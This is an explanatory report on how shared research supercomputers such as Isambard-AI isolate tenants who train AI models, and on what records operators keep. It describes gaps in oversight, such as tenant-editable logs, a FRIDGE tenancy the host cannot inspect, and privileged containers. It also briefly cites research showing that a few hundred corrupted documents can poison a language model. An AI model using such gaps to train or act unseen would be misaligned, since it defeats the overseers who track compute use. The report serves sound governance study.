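# Isolation and oversight of shared research computers used to train AI models

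## How shared research computers separate users and record their work

A shared research computer is a machine, or a group of linked machines, on which many people and projects run their work. Universities and governments operate such computers for all kinds of science. Researchers now also use them to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers (its weights) step by step until its output fits a body of data. The operator is the body that runs the machine, including its hardware and system software. A tenant is a user, project or organisation that shares the machine with others. The operator has to keep tenants from reading, changing or disturbing one another's work, which engineers call isolation, and also has to know whether tenants use the machine for its intended purpose. Some measures help with both tasks, but others isolate tenants by hiding their work from everyone,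 including the operator.

Researchers share machines mainly because most of them need a large one only occasionally. Poldrack (2026), in *Anatomy of a high-performance computing system*, calls this pattern "bursty", which means a private machine would sit idle most of the time. A central system also has professional administrators, as well as power and cooling that a home-built cluster often lacks. The largest machines cost too much for researchers to buy individually. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, in *Isambard-AI*, put the cost of that British national machine at over £300 million across an expected five to six years of service.

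### Batch clusters and research clouds

Most university systems are batch clusters, which are made up of individual servers called nodes. Nodes used to train models often have four or eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). Tenants normally run programs on these nodes by submitting jobs to a scheduler such as Slurm. Each job names a program and the resources it needs. The scheduler queues the jobs, assigns them to nodes and records who ran what. All nodes mount a shared file system that the operator administers.

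A fast network called the interconnect links the nodes. InfiniBand is a common interconnect. According to Poldrack, InfiniBand and high-speed Ethernet both move a lot of data at once, but a message crosses InfiniBand at least ten times faster. InfiniBand also offers remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one node read or write another's memory without going through the operating system's network software.

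A research cloud gives users virtual machines instead. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical server and controls their access to its processors, memory and GPUs. Users usually get administrator rights inside their virtual machine, so they can install what they like, and they can keep it running for as long as their allocation lasts. Jetstream2 is one such cloud in the US.

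A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the host, whereas each virtual machine has its own kernel.

Real systems mix these forms. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster on which command-line jobs run directly on the host unless the user names a container. Sessions in Jupyter, a browser-based programming tool, always run inside a container. The operators offer virtual machines for work that needs stronger isolation. They defend the loose default by calling theirs a "semi-trusted" research cluster, a judgement about the users rather than the technology.

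### The four zones of NIST SP 800-223

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) as Special Publication 800-223. It divides a high-performance computing system into four zones. Users log in and transfer data through the access zone. The management zone holds the scheduler, the configuration and the logs. Jobs run in the computing zone, and the data storage zone contains the shared file systems. The publication offers this division as a general conceptual guide, not a list of requirements.

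A companion document, SP 800-234, comes closer to setting requirements. NIST announced the final version on 4 May 2026 (*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems and tailor 60 controls. The public draft from a year earlier, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), set out who may enter each zone. All authorised accounts may enter the access zone, but only administrators may enter the management and storage zones. Users may enter the computing zone, but only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. The draft also acknowledged that a system with several tenants might need a further overlay, so it is not a complete standard for shared research computers.

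### One training job, from login to checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to train a language model with one billion weights on 64 GPUs spread over sixteen nodes of a batch cluster.

She begins on a login node in the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. On a popular system, hundreds of people may use that node at once. Guo and colleagues warn that these users can see one another's commands and submitted jobs, and that one user may be able to use a network port another has opened. User accounts, file permissions and a second login factor keep users separate. The system logs her login, and the operator stores the logs in the management zone.

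Users submit jobs to a scheduler that all tenants share. By default, a user may be able to get reports on everybody's jobs with a single command, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024). In the Slurm scheduler, a setting called PrivateData hides job records from other tenants. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, states in the reporting command's manual that the administrator's account still retrieves every user's jobs, so the setting doesn't reduce the operator's oversight.

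Job records detail the resources a job used but may reveal little about the work itself. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm can log every job and every step within a job, running or finished. In a sample record from Mississippi State University's user guide, job 100272, named "test.sh", held 72 processors in a group of GPU nodes under a numbered account and ended because its time ran out. One of its steps is named "HelloWorld". Both names come from the tenant's own files and may have nothing to do with the work.

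Since version 21.08, Slurm has also stored the command line used to submit each job, according to a reply in SchedMD's support ticket *expand new record fields "command" to sacct*. It keeps the script, the file of commands that the job executes, only if the site has turned on a particular setting. Even a saved script may contain little more than a line that starts a program in the tenant's own directory, and the tenant can rewrite that program the next day.

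The scheduler then places the job on nodes in the computing zone. In the default configuration, it may put several users' jobs on the same node. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* describes how one job can request more memory than the node has, causing the node and every job on it to fail. The supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore gives whole nodes to one user at a time. This wastes some capacity, but it also helps with oversight. When the operator collects telemetry (readings such as power draw and GPU utilisation) while a job runs, it knows whose work each reading reflects.

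Nodes still pass from one user to the next, and data can stay behind in memory and in the GPUs. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs or rebooting nodes between jobs, and the overlay's draft also called for operators to clear GPU data before the next user arrives. Clearing this data also destroys anything an investigator might have found in it, so operators have to collect whatever they want to know about a job's contents while the job runs.

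The ordinary security log may well collect little in the computing zone, where training takes place, and is likely to be thinner there than in any other zone. In its draft, NIST followed US government guidance that gives logging the highest priority in the management zone and the lowest in the computing zone, because thousands of nodes working in parallel report the same event many times and the volume can slow the machine. NIST also called a list of permitted software impractical where users write their own programs, and it limited integrity checks to system software. Containers reduce the record further because, as Guo and colleagues note, some auditing tools cannot observe what a container holds.

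### The traffic between GPUs

A job on 64 GPUs has to keep them in step, and the commonest way to do so is data-parallel training. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the training examples. From its share it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. The GPUs then exchange their gradients and average them,

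$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k ,$$

where $K$ is the number of GPUs and $g_k$ the gradient from GPU number $k$. Every copy applies the same average $g$, so the copies stay identical, and the cycle repeats.

At two bytes per number, the gradient of a one-billion-weight model takes up 2 gigabytes, and in the usual ring-shaped exchange each node sends nearly twice that at every step. This takes about 3 seconds over a 10-gigabit Ethernet link and about 0.3 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers would take nearly four days on the slower link and about nine hours on the faster one if none of them overlapped with computation, though in practice software overlaps some of them. Operators buy fast interconnects to reduce this delay. Because the exchange happens at every step, an ordinary data-parallel run produces heavy, regular traffic between nodes, which an operator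 can in principle measure at its network switches.

Network traffic is easier to count than to inspect. RDMA bypasses the kernel and so loses the kernel's protections, and Guo and colleagues add that the speed and novelty of these networks make suspicious activity hard to detect. Encryption would keep one tenant from reading another's traffic, but NIST judged in its draft that encryption might be impractical inside the machine for now, and suggested using private networks that can't be reached from outside instead.

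Operators can also restrict connections between users' processes. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) describes the rule on MIT SuperCloud, which allows one process to connect to another if both belong to the same user, if the connecting user belongs to the listening process's group, or if either process is an exempt system service. Collaborators can open a service to their project by switching to the project's group before starting the service. The operator must know which user owns each process to enforce such a rule, as it does on a cluster where it administers every node.

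### The checkpoint

The training job periodically saves a checkpoint from which training can resume. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and often the state of the optimiser, the procedure that updates them. On a batch cluster, the job normally writes checkpoints to the scratch area of the shared file system. All tenants share this storage, and the nodes' operating systems enforce the permissions that stop tenants from opening each other's files. This protection fails if an outsider mounts the file system from their own machine because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a rogue machine with that access controls all the data.

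The file's metadata shows its owner, name, size and date. Large files of equal size saved at regular intervals are consistent with a training run, but a simulation that saves its state can leave the same pattern. This evidence is also temporary. According to Poldrack, scratch areas commonly delete files after 60 to 90 days without use, and a tenant can delete its own files sooner.

An administrator can normally open the checkpoint too, unless it is encrypted with a key that only the user or group holds. Guo and colleagues, who write with data protection in mind, highly recommend such fine-grained protection where possible. However, it makes it harder for the operator to check what tenants train, because user-held keys shut out the operator as well as other tenants. PrivateData hides a job only from other tenants.

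### The same job on a research cloud

On a research cloud, a researcher asks the operator for a virtual machine with GPUs and logs in to it. She shares the physical server, network and storage hardware with other tenants. The hypervisor and the operator's software-defined virtual networks separate her work from theirs. This separation can be finer than a cluster's because the operator can put each multi-node workload in its own compartment, as Guo and colleagues note.

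In a commercial cloud, Guo and colleagues explain, the provider is typically responsible for everything beneath the customer's operating system, including the hardware, and the customer is responsible for the rest. If a research cloud divides responsibility the same way, the tenant holds the login log, the list of running programs and the job history (if the tenant runs a scheduler at all), because these are inside the virtual machine. The operator still knows who requested the machine, how large it is, how long it has existed and how much traffic has left it. But the request doesn't show whether the machine has spent a month training a model or sitting idle.

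Some platforms add a managed layer on top of the cloud that recovers part of the record. *AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) describes one that joins research clouds in five countries. It offers persistent environments and a batch mode that holds resources only during a training run. The platform assembles a history of each model from metadata that its components already produce. This limits the history to the detail those components allow, a tradeoff made for easy adoption.

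### Three overseers and three questions

An overseer is anyone whose job is to check what tenants do with a machine. The operator is the overseer closest to the machine. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, oversees its own staff and projects. An outside body, such as an auditor or a regulator, usually has no account on the machine and depends on what the operator and developer provide. All three ask who is using the machine, how much of it they use, and for what.

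A batch cluster's records can be used to trace a job fairly reliably to an account, though not to a person if people share passwords. The scheduler's record also gives at least an upper limit on how much computation a job performed. A job that held 64 GPUs for 48 hours, each capable of at most $10^{15}$ FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, the usual unit for the size of a training run), cannot have performed more than about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. It may have performed far fewer, because a job can hold GPUs without using them.

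The purpose of a job is hard to check, and operators often rely on paperwork to do it. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, lends a Slurm cluster to outside researchers under published conditions. It approves each project in advance, asks for a research update at up to three review points a year, limits jobs to 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and suspends people who work on anything other than their approved project. Projects that improve a model's general capabilities are not allowed. The conditions mention no technical check on what a job computes, and it is hard to see what check would establish its purpose, since a safety experiment and a capabilities experiment can run nearly the same training code.

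The developer knows the purpose of the work best but also has the most reason to describe it favorably, and any record that a tenant controls has this problem. A tenant with administrator rights inside its own virtual machine can edit a log, delete it, set back the clock or never turn logging on. The scheduler's record is harder to avoid or alter, because the tenant can get GPUs only through the scheduler and has no access to the zone where the record is stored. A tenant's log can still be useful. It may contain the data, the settings and how the model's error changed during training, none of which the operator has, and an overseer can check it against the operator's totals. For example, a log that reports 500 GPU-hours is inconsistent with an operator's total of 5,000 for the same account.

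Operator records also have weaknesses. Guo and colleagues observe that on some systems, administrator rights on one compute node may give administrator rights on all of them, so a tenant who breaks out of a job could reach the logs too. Some developers operate the clusters they train on, so an outside body that relies on the operator's records is trusting the developer it is supposed to check.

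## Access control and network separation on Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI supercomputer, through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. Researchers and companies across the country train models on it. The organization that keeps the records is therefore usually not the one that trains the model, which avoids the conflict of interest a developer has when it operates its own cluster.

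Isambard-AI contains 5,448 NVIDIA superchips, each joining a processor to a GPU. Alam, Woods and colleagues, in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, count 42 nodes in its first phase and 1,320 in its second, which comes to four superchips per node. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the machine and Slingshot, the network that connects its nodes.

Close to 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. One team trained a language model for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages. Another monitors dairy cattle for early signs of illness. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, worked with the company Anthropic and The Alan Turing Institute and found that a few hundred corrupted documents can compromise a language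 model. Prima Mente, which develops models of early Alzheimer's disease, uses sensitive blood-test data from the National Health Service (NHS). The centre's staff of about 35 can't follow 4,000 users by hand, so they depend on automatic controls and records.

Some of these tenants get a large share of the machine. Newcomers can receive up to 10,000 GPU-hours and national science projects up to a million, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. A million GPU-hours would occupy every superchip for a little over a week.

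### From a university login to a node

Supercomputing centres traditionally create an account for each user and manage its password or key. Alam and colleagues did not want to hold users' credentials, so they built a federated system in which each user's own institution confirms their identity.

Once an Isambard-AI project is approved, a website called AIRRPortal creates its accounts, storage and permissions within seconds. When a researcher signs in, the system's identity broker sends her to MyAccessID, an identity service that passes her on to her own university's login page. She needs both a password and a second factor. The broker then receives her confirmed identity, and the operator's access lists determine what she may use. Williams explains in *What Isambard has learned from the cloud* that authentication (establishing who somebody is) happens entirely off-site, while authorisation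 (deciding what she may do) happens locally. Her permissions are temporary and come from her role in a particular project.

To reach the command line, she also needs a certificate for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The Bristol team wrote two open-source programs for this. Conch issues the certificates, and Clifton manages the connection from the researcher's own computer. Each certificate expires quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Her connection passes through a bastion, a guarded relay in front of the machine, to a login node. Jupyter sessions take a separate route for web services.

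Isambard-AI's login system ties a job to a person more firmly than an ordinary password does. To share her access, a researcher would have to lend out her university login and second factor, or a certificate that will soon expire. But Bristol has to trust other institutions to check their own members properly.

Unlike ordinary users, administrators connect through a private network and sign in with a separate identity provider. Each can access only the parts of the system their role requires, and their everyday user accounts carry none of these rights. This limits the damage from a stolen account and protects the logs, because an attacker who takes over a researcher's account gains no access to the management systems.

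In the design that Alam and colleagues present, the login services and data centres send their logs to a central security system that collects events and raises alerts. An external security company also receives the logs. In 2024 the team planned to store them off-site and connect them to a university system that could cut off the network in an emergency. A tenant who broke out of a job and erased the traces on one node would still have to erase the copies elsewhere. But the logs cover logins and system events, so they are much more useful for finding an intruder than for finding an authorised researcher who trains a model they shouldn't.

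### Why the designers did not rely on virtual machines

The login system follows NIST's division of a supercomputer into zones and controls who enters each one. It does much less to separate tenants whose jobs are already running. A cloud would give each tenant a virtual machine and a virtual network. Isambard-AI's designers say they could not readily adopt this kind of isolation because they had to offer bare-metal performance, the speed programs reach when they run directly on the hardware rather than in a virtual machine.

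The network makes separating tenants particularly difficult. Virtual networks built in software are usually too slow for supercomputing because every message has to pass through simulated components (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*). Some InfiniBand cards avoid this problem by appearing to the node as several separate cards, so each tenant can have its own. Slingshot's cards did not support this when the paper was written.

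Some tenants nevertheless want what a cloud offers. In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) mention analysing sensitive data and keeping AI models online in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. The team from Bristol and HPE tried to serve these tenants with Kubernetes, a program that starts containers across many nodes and replaces them when they fail. Kubernetes groups containers into pods that each share one network address. The team treats Kubernetes as an addition to Slurm, which will still schedule the largest jobs, so most big training runs on Isambard-AI should continue to leave ordinary scheduler records.

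### How Slingshot separates traffic

Kubernetes uses rules called network policies to control which pods may communicate. These policies apply to ordinary internet-style traffic but not to RDMA, which bypasses the kernel, so a policy that forbids two pods to communicate does not block fast RDMA messages between them.

Friese and colleagues describe RDMA in two stages. A program first requests an endpoint, which is a set of queues for sending and receiving messages, from the network card's driver in the kernel. The driver can refuse the request. Once the program has an endpoint, it writes messages straight into the queues and the card picks them up without involving the kernel, so the kernel can check the program only when it requests the endpoint.

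Slingshot's separation relies on that check and on a label called a virtual network identifier (VNI). This is a whole number that marks out one private network within the physical one. On each node, privileged software also maintains entries called CXI services, which list who may use which VNIs. A message then travels as follows:

1. A program asks for an endpoint on a particular VNI.
2. The driver looks for a CXI service that covers both the program and the VNI. Without one, the request fails.
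3. The sending card attaches the VNI to every packet that leaves the endpoint.
4. The switch forwards a packet only if the sending and receiving cards both have permission to use its VNI.
5. The receiving card delivers the packet only to an endpoint with the right address and the same VNI.

The tenant's program never attaches the label itself, so it can't relabel its packets to enter somebody else's network. Once the program has an endpoint, it keeps it, because the driver doesn't repeat the check for later messages. Removing a tenant from the list would stop it from opening new endpoints but would not, by itself, close existing ones.

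### Why a user ID is a weak key

The driver normally identifies a program by its Linux user or group ID. This works under Slurm because ordinary users can't change their IDs, and Slurm creates the right CXI service on each node when a job starts.

Slingshot's standard driver identifies tenants by user ID, which is unreliable when they use containers. Linux can give a container its own list of users, and a tenant may be the administrator inside it without having special rights on the host. She can then take any other tenant's user ID inside the container and could get an endpoint on that tenant's VNI.

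Making the driver look up the user's real ID on the host would not work either, according to Friese and colleagues. Kubernetes manages identities in its own system and runs all its containers under a single host user, so the driver would find the same ID for every tenant and could not tell them apart.

Friese and colleagues solve this by identifying the container by its network namespace, the separate set of network devices and addresses that Linux gives to a container or pod. The kernel gives each namespace a number, which programs inside the container can't change. They altered the driver so that a CXI service can list a namespace number in place of a user. This also fits how Linux already uses namespaces, since programs in the same one share all of its ordinary network devices.

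The tenant requests a VNI by adding one line to the job's description. A controller takes an unused number from a database and reserves it for the job. As Kubernetes builds each container, a plugin with elevated rights reads the new namespace's number and creates a CXI service that connects that namespace to the reserved VNI. These steps happen before the tenant's own program starts. If the plugin can't obtain a VNI, the container doesn't start.

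Reusing a VNI is risky because a job may officially end while one of its containers is still shutting down, and that container might then share the VNI with the next tenant. Friese and colleagues therefore keep a released VNI out of use for more than 30 seconds and give each container at most 30 seconds to stop.

The database also logs every allocation and release of a private network. An operator that keeps this log can later establish which job had which network and when, so the measure that separates tenants also creates a record for an overseer. The record does not include the content of messages or the volume of traffic.

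### The tests on Isambard-AI

Friese and colleagues measured how their method affected performance on two nodes of a test system. Bandwidth and latency (the delay before a message arrives) stayed within about 1 per cent of their values without the method. The median job took 3.5 per cent longer to start when they submitted jobs at a rate that rose and fell, and 1.6 per cent longer when they submitted 500 at once. They did not report an attempt to break the isolation.

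Watson and colleagues tested the isolation between containers after adapting the software to Isambard-AI's ARM processors. They first confirmed that two containers with the same VNI could exchange messages, both on the same node and across two nodes. When they changed the VNI on one side, communication stopped. Finally, they gave a third container the VNI and CXI service number of one of the first two and tried to use it to eavesdrop. It couldn't create an endpoint because it was in the wrong network namespace.

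This last test is the most informative because it means that neither number has to stay secret. A tenant who discovers another's VNI cannot use it from her own namespace. Watson and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it covers only one attack. They report no tests of whether a tenant could slow others down by flooding the network or infer what others are doing from changes in delay, and none in which the attacker had already broken out of the container.

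The same researchers measured latency and bandwidth between nodes. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds between Kubernetes containers, with or without VNI isolation, and about 2.22 microseconds on bare metal. The isolation added no meaningful delay, and the extra 0.89 microseconds came with Kubernetes. Watson and colleagues attribute the extra time to the boundary between network namespaces. That explanation may be incomplete, since Friese and colleagues also ran their containers under Kubernetes and found almost no difference from the bare host.

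Peak bandwidth, which matters more for training than latency, still reached Slingshot's maximum of 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, each node in the earlier example of a one-billion-weight model training on sixteen nodes needs about 0.15 seconds to exchange its gradients in a ring. The exchange takes 30 successive transfers, so an extra 0.89 microseconds on each adds about 27 microseconds, or less than one part in 5,000. A researcher would therefore have little reason to refuse the isolation because of its effect on speed.

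Watson and colleagues also tested the method on the kind of sandbox that AISI's researchers want. They split Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion weights, across eight GPUs on two nodes and sent it 20 requests per second. With VNI isolation on, the model took less than half as long to produce each token (a word or part of a word) as it did in two standard set-ups without Kubernetes. The isolation can't be the reason for this, and Watson and colleagues concede that they had inadvertently optimised their own set-up. The result therefore shows only that a large model can run at a useful speed with this isolation.

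The sandbox also revealed a hardware limit. Each isolated pod needs its own CXI service, and each network card has only three slots available for users' services. This hardly affects a training job that fills whole nodes with a few large pods, but it would matter on a node shared by many small tenants. Watson and colleagues suggest letting several pods use one CXI service, since a single service can manage more than one VNI, but they first want to know how AI programs use the card's resources.

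### FRIDGE, a tenancy that the host should not see into

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data, such as medical records, without taking copies away. According to ADR UK, a partnership that gives researchers access to government data, two members of staff in accredited TREs independently check each result before the researcher may take it out.

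Trusted research environments (TREs) generally lack the GPUs to train large models, and supercomputers don't usually meet a TRE's rules. FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) is an attempt to combine the two. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, led the project with University College London, Cambridge and Bristol. DARE UK (2026), the programme that funded it, reported in July 2026 that the team had implemented FRIDGE on Isambard-AI and on Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge.

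*FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) explains how to extend an existing TRE into the supercomputer. The host, Bristol in the case of Isambard-AI, cuts off a group of nodes from the internet and the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to the institution that runs the TRE, such as the Turing or King's College London. This home institution configures the nodes as part of its own environment and connects them to it through an encrypted tunnel. The home institution is then a tenant on the machine, which Bristol still operates.

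The nodes form two networks. An access network receives traffic from the home institution, and an isolated network holds the data and runs the jobs. The Alan Turing Institute permits three kinds of connection between them, for management commands, job requests and container image downloads. The isolated network has no other way out, so even a job that broke out of its container and took over its node would have no route for sending the data outside.

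These measures protect the data from other tenants, but the design also calls for protection from the host. The Alan Turing Institute's *Architecture and Governance* requires data, processes and network traffic inside the tenancy to be opaque both to other tenancies and to the host system. If Bristol can't see the data, the home institution's rules continue to apply to it, and the institutions can avoid complex data-sharing agreements. A hospital that would hesitate to copy its brain scans to a supercomputer used by 4,000 strangers might accept an extension of a TRE it already trusts.

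For most tenants, however, the host is also the organisation best placed to monitor their work. On an ordinary part of Isambard-AI, Bristol's administrators could inspect a suspicious job's processes and files. Inside a FRIDGE tenancy, they have agreed not to inspect the computation or the patients' data. A researcher with permission to study heart disease could train some other model there without leaving any sign in the records Bristol normally reads.

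For now, this secrecy depends partly on the host keeping to the hosting agreement. O'Reilly acknowledges that the host cannot legally look inside the tenancy but has the technical means to do so. Encryption protects the stored data, but the host controls the hardware on which the jobs run. He thinks this may not be enough for highly sensitive data and is working on a successor, TRUSTEE, that would add confidential computing, a hardware protection that prevents even the machine's owner from reading a running job. The host would then be unable to see the data or what the tenant does with it, even in an emergency.

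### Who keeps which records

FRIDGE moves much of the oversight from the host to the home institution. The Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides the work between the two and gives a smaller part to a resource allocator, the body that grants time on the machine. The principle is to leave the host with as little responsibility as possible. The *Shared Responsibility Model* lists each party's duties but not log files, so the third column of the table is inferred from those duties and from how the software works.

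| Party | Duties under FRIDGE | Records it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Resource allocator | Approves requests for computing time; monitors use of the platform | Project applications; GPU-hours granted and used |
| Host (Bristol) | Runs the hardware, network and Kubernetes clusters; isolates the tenancy; dismantles it at the end | Which nodes the tenancy occupied and for how long; their power draw; configuration requests; confirmation of deletion |
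| Home institution (such as the Turing) | Accredits researchers; controls identities, encryption, code and outputs | Who submitted each job; job specifications; container images; results released |
| Research team | Uploads data; submits jobs; retrieves results | Research plan; code; training logs |
| Data owner (such as an NHS body) | Approves the use of its data; sets conditions | Approved plan; assurance that the host has deleted the data |

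The login system described above does not identify the researcher who submits a FRIDGE job. The researcher signs in to the TRE at their home institution, and the request arrives through the tunnel under a key that the institution controls. Bristol provides accounts only for the institution's administrators. Bristol could therefore tell an investigator which institution a job came from, but would have to ask that institution who started it.

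The scheduler, Slurm, also records less about work run through Kubernetes. To build their Kubernetes cluster, Watson and colleagues reserved a group of nodes in Slurm and stopped ordinary jobs from running there. Slurm can record that the nodes were reserved, but it doesn't manage the jobs that Kubernetes starts on them. The reservation sets an upper limit on the computation, but it can't show whether the tenant ran one large training job or several hundred small analyses.

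The home institution has its own obligations. The *SAFE Setting Principles* from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, require TRE providers to collect logs of access and activity. SATRE, the British specification that FRIDGE follows, requires audits of the organisation that runs a TRE. Its plan for linked environments also includes sharing security logs between the partners, which could give the host some warning of problems inside a tenancy.

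These rules are meant to protect the people in the data. An auditor applying them asks whether each researcher had approval and whether a result could identify a patient. A reviewer concerned about dangerous AI models would ask how large the training run was and what the finished model can do. The home institution holds most of the evidence for both inquiries, but its staff have training and legal duties only for the first. The allocator judges whether a project is suitable before it starts, then monitors how much of the machine the project uses.

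The exit check is the most promising place to look more closely, because a trained model has to leave the tenancy before anyone can use it elsewhere. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so releasing it may disclose medical records. DARE UK's webinar slides describe a trial in which the Eastern England Secure Data Environment, an NHS TRE, used a tool called SACRO-ML to assess this risk. The team found that the tool made their release decisions more structured, but that it was slow, complex to set up and gave little indication of an assessment's progress. AIRR-BRIDGE, a follow-on to FRIDGE for larger workloads, is to include the tool. SACRO-ML assesses whether a model reveals its training data, so reviewers would need a different test to detect an unapproved model in a harmless-looking file.

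Evidence also disappears at the end of a project. The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE Lifecycle and Data Flow* requires that the home institution and the data owner receive a guarantee that sensitive data has been deleted or cannot be recovered. Intermediate checkpoints trained on medical records would probably fall under the same rule, because they may contain traces of those records. An auditor re-examining the training run a year later would then depend on whatever the home institution had exported beforehand.

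FRIDGE users are still subject to oversight. They need accreditation, an approved project and an allocation before they can run anything, which is more than many university clusters require. But no single body has the whole record. Bristol knows how much hardware a tenancy used and the home institution knows which jobs ran, so an outside overseer would need information from both to check the jobs against the hardware use. DARE UK reached a related conclusion from its six early projects, where the remaining barriers had more to do with governance, policy and coordination than with technology alone.

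### What the deployment still lacks

Watson and colleagues present their FRIDGE installation as a working demonstration and acknowledge its weaknesses. The most serious weakness is in the privileges given to jobs. The Turing's design requires jobs to run without special rights, but on Isambard-AI, jobs that use Slingshot need software libraries from the host. To let containers load these libraries, Watson and colleagues gave "privileged" status to the whole Kubernetes namespace in which jobs run. (A Kubernetes namespace is an administrative grouping, unrelated to the network namespaces described earlier.) Kubernetes places very few restrictions on containers with this status, and they may be able to reach the host's files and processes.

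This broad permission weakens the main argument for the VNI method. The method relies on tenants being unable to leave their own network namespace, but a program with enough rights on the host might enter another one. Watson and colleagues say the permission undermines the cluster's isolation model, though they don't claim that anyone has entered another namespace this way. They propose narrower rules for what each job may request. The test with the third container would be worth repeating with an attacker who has the same privileges as a FRIDGE job.

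Isolation also depends on giving every job that can reach the Slingshot card its own VNI. Rather than rely on researchers to request one, Watson and colleagues put the VNI request into the job templates that FRIDGE supplies. For the model-hosting service, they wrote a rule that adds the request whenever it is missing. The version of the plugin available to them could not share one VNI between several jobs, so even jobs from the same project couldn't exchange data over Slingshot.

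All of this depends on several loosely connected programs working together. One of them, which gives containers access to the network card, began as software for agricultural sensors and has had no activity for more than a year. Watson and colleagues think it is probably no longer maintained, which would leave nobody to fix a security flaw in it. The driver is more likely to be maintained, because HPE is adding the changes by Friese and colleagues to release candidates for version 14 of the Slingshot software.

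Storage is also a constraint because the installation keeps its encrypted data on drives inside the nodes, and capacity grows only when the tenancy gets more nodes. The storage was enough for a demonstration, but the projects waiting to use FRIDGE need much more. O'Reilly lists a collection of 170,000 brain scans from 40,000 patients, and UK Biobank, which follows half a million people. He wants to host a single shared copy of each dataset, and Watson and colleagues plan to investigate shared storage for several tenants. Encrypted local drives also prevent the operator from seeing the file names, sizes and dates that can help identify checkpoints on a shared file system.

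FRIDGE runs its jobs through Argo Workflows, a program that keeps an entry for each finished job until someone deletes it. On Isambard-AI, a job's VNI stays reserved as long as that entry exists, so finished jobs were using up the supply of VNIs and would eventually have left none for new jobs. Watson and colleagues solved this by setting a time limit, after which the system deletes the entry and frees the VNI.

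The same deletion removes the cluster's record of what the job ran and how it ended. Argo can archive finished workflows, and Watson and colleagues planned to investigate this "to maintain auditability", but had not yet done so when they wrote. The VNI database may still show that a job was assigned a number and later released it. To learn what the job did, an auditor who arrived after the time limit would have to ask the home institution for its own log of submitted jobs.

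## Sharing one GPU between users

On Isambard-AI, private network labels (VNIs) keep tenants' traffic between GPUs separate, but they don't help when two tenants use the same GPU. Large training runs rarely share a GPU, because they can fill every one they get. But a student testing code, or a small model answering occasional questions, may leave most of an expensive GPU idle, so operators divide some GPUs between tenants. The method they choose affects what tenants can learn about one another and what the operator can see of their work.

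### Four ways to assign a card

A GPU has its own memory and a cache, a smaller and faster store for recently used data. Each program uses its own memory addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations, keeping recent translations in a buffer. The driver is software that controls the GPU and passes programs' requests to it. Tenants who share any of these parts can slow one another down, and information can pass between them through the delays.

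With passthrough, the hypervisor gives a whole card to one virtual machine, and the tenant's own driver controls it. Nobody else uses the card's cache or memory while it is assigned to that machine. Tenants on the same server may still share the PCIe bus, which connects the processors to the GPUs, and sometimes NVLink, a faster direct link between GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) reports leaks through NVLink on servers with P100 and V100 GPUs, both old models.

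NVIDIA GPUs use time-sharing by default, which means programs take turns using the whole GPU for short periods. Each program has its own table of memory addresses, so it can't simply read another's data, but they all share the same cache, translation buffers and driver.

With virtual GPUs, tenants also take turns, but each has a fixed portion of memory. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes how a manager program in the hypervisor creates the virtual GPUs and assigns them to virtual machines. Each virtual GPU looks like a physical card to the tenant.

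NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, introduced in 2020 with the A100, splits a card's hardware into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own computing units, share of the cache and channels to memory, so tenants can run at the same time. The partitions still share some parts of the card. *Veiled Pathways* describes leaks between partitions through the changing speed of the card's memory and through its video hardware.

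| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Where the driver runs | What the host can probably read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole card by passthrough | PCIe bus, host memory, sometimes NVLink, the server's power supply | Inside the tenant's virtual machine | Who holds the card and for how long; the server's total power draw; little from the card itself |
| Time-sharing | Cache, address translation, memory paths, driver, power | On the host | Readings for the whole card; which programs use it |
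| Virtual GPU | Cache, address translation, memory paths, the hypervisor's manager program, power | Inside each virtual machine, beneath a manager in the hypervisor | Readings for the whole card; the size and owner of each virtual GPU |
| MIG partitions in containers | PCIe bus, memory speed, video hardware, driver, power; address translation on some older cards | On the host | Readings for the whole card, and perhaps for each partition |

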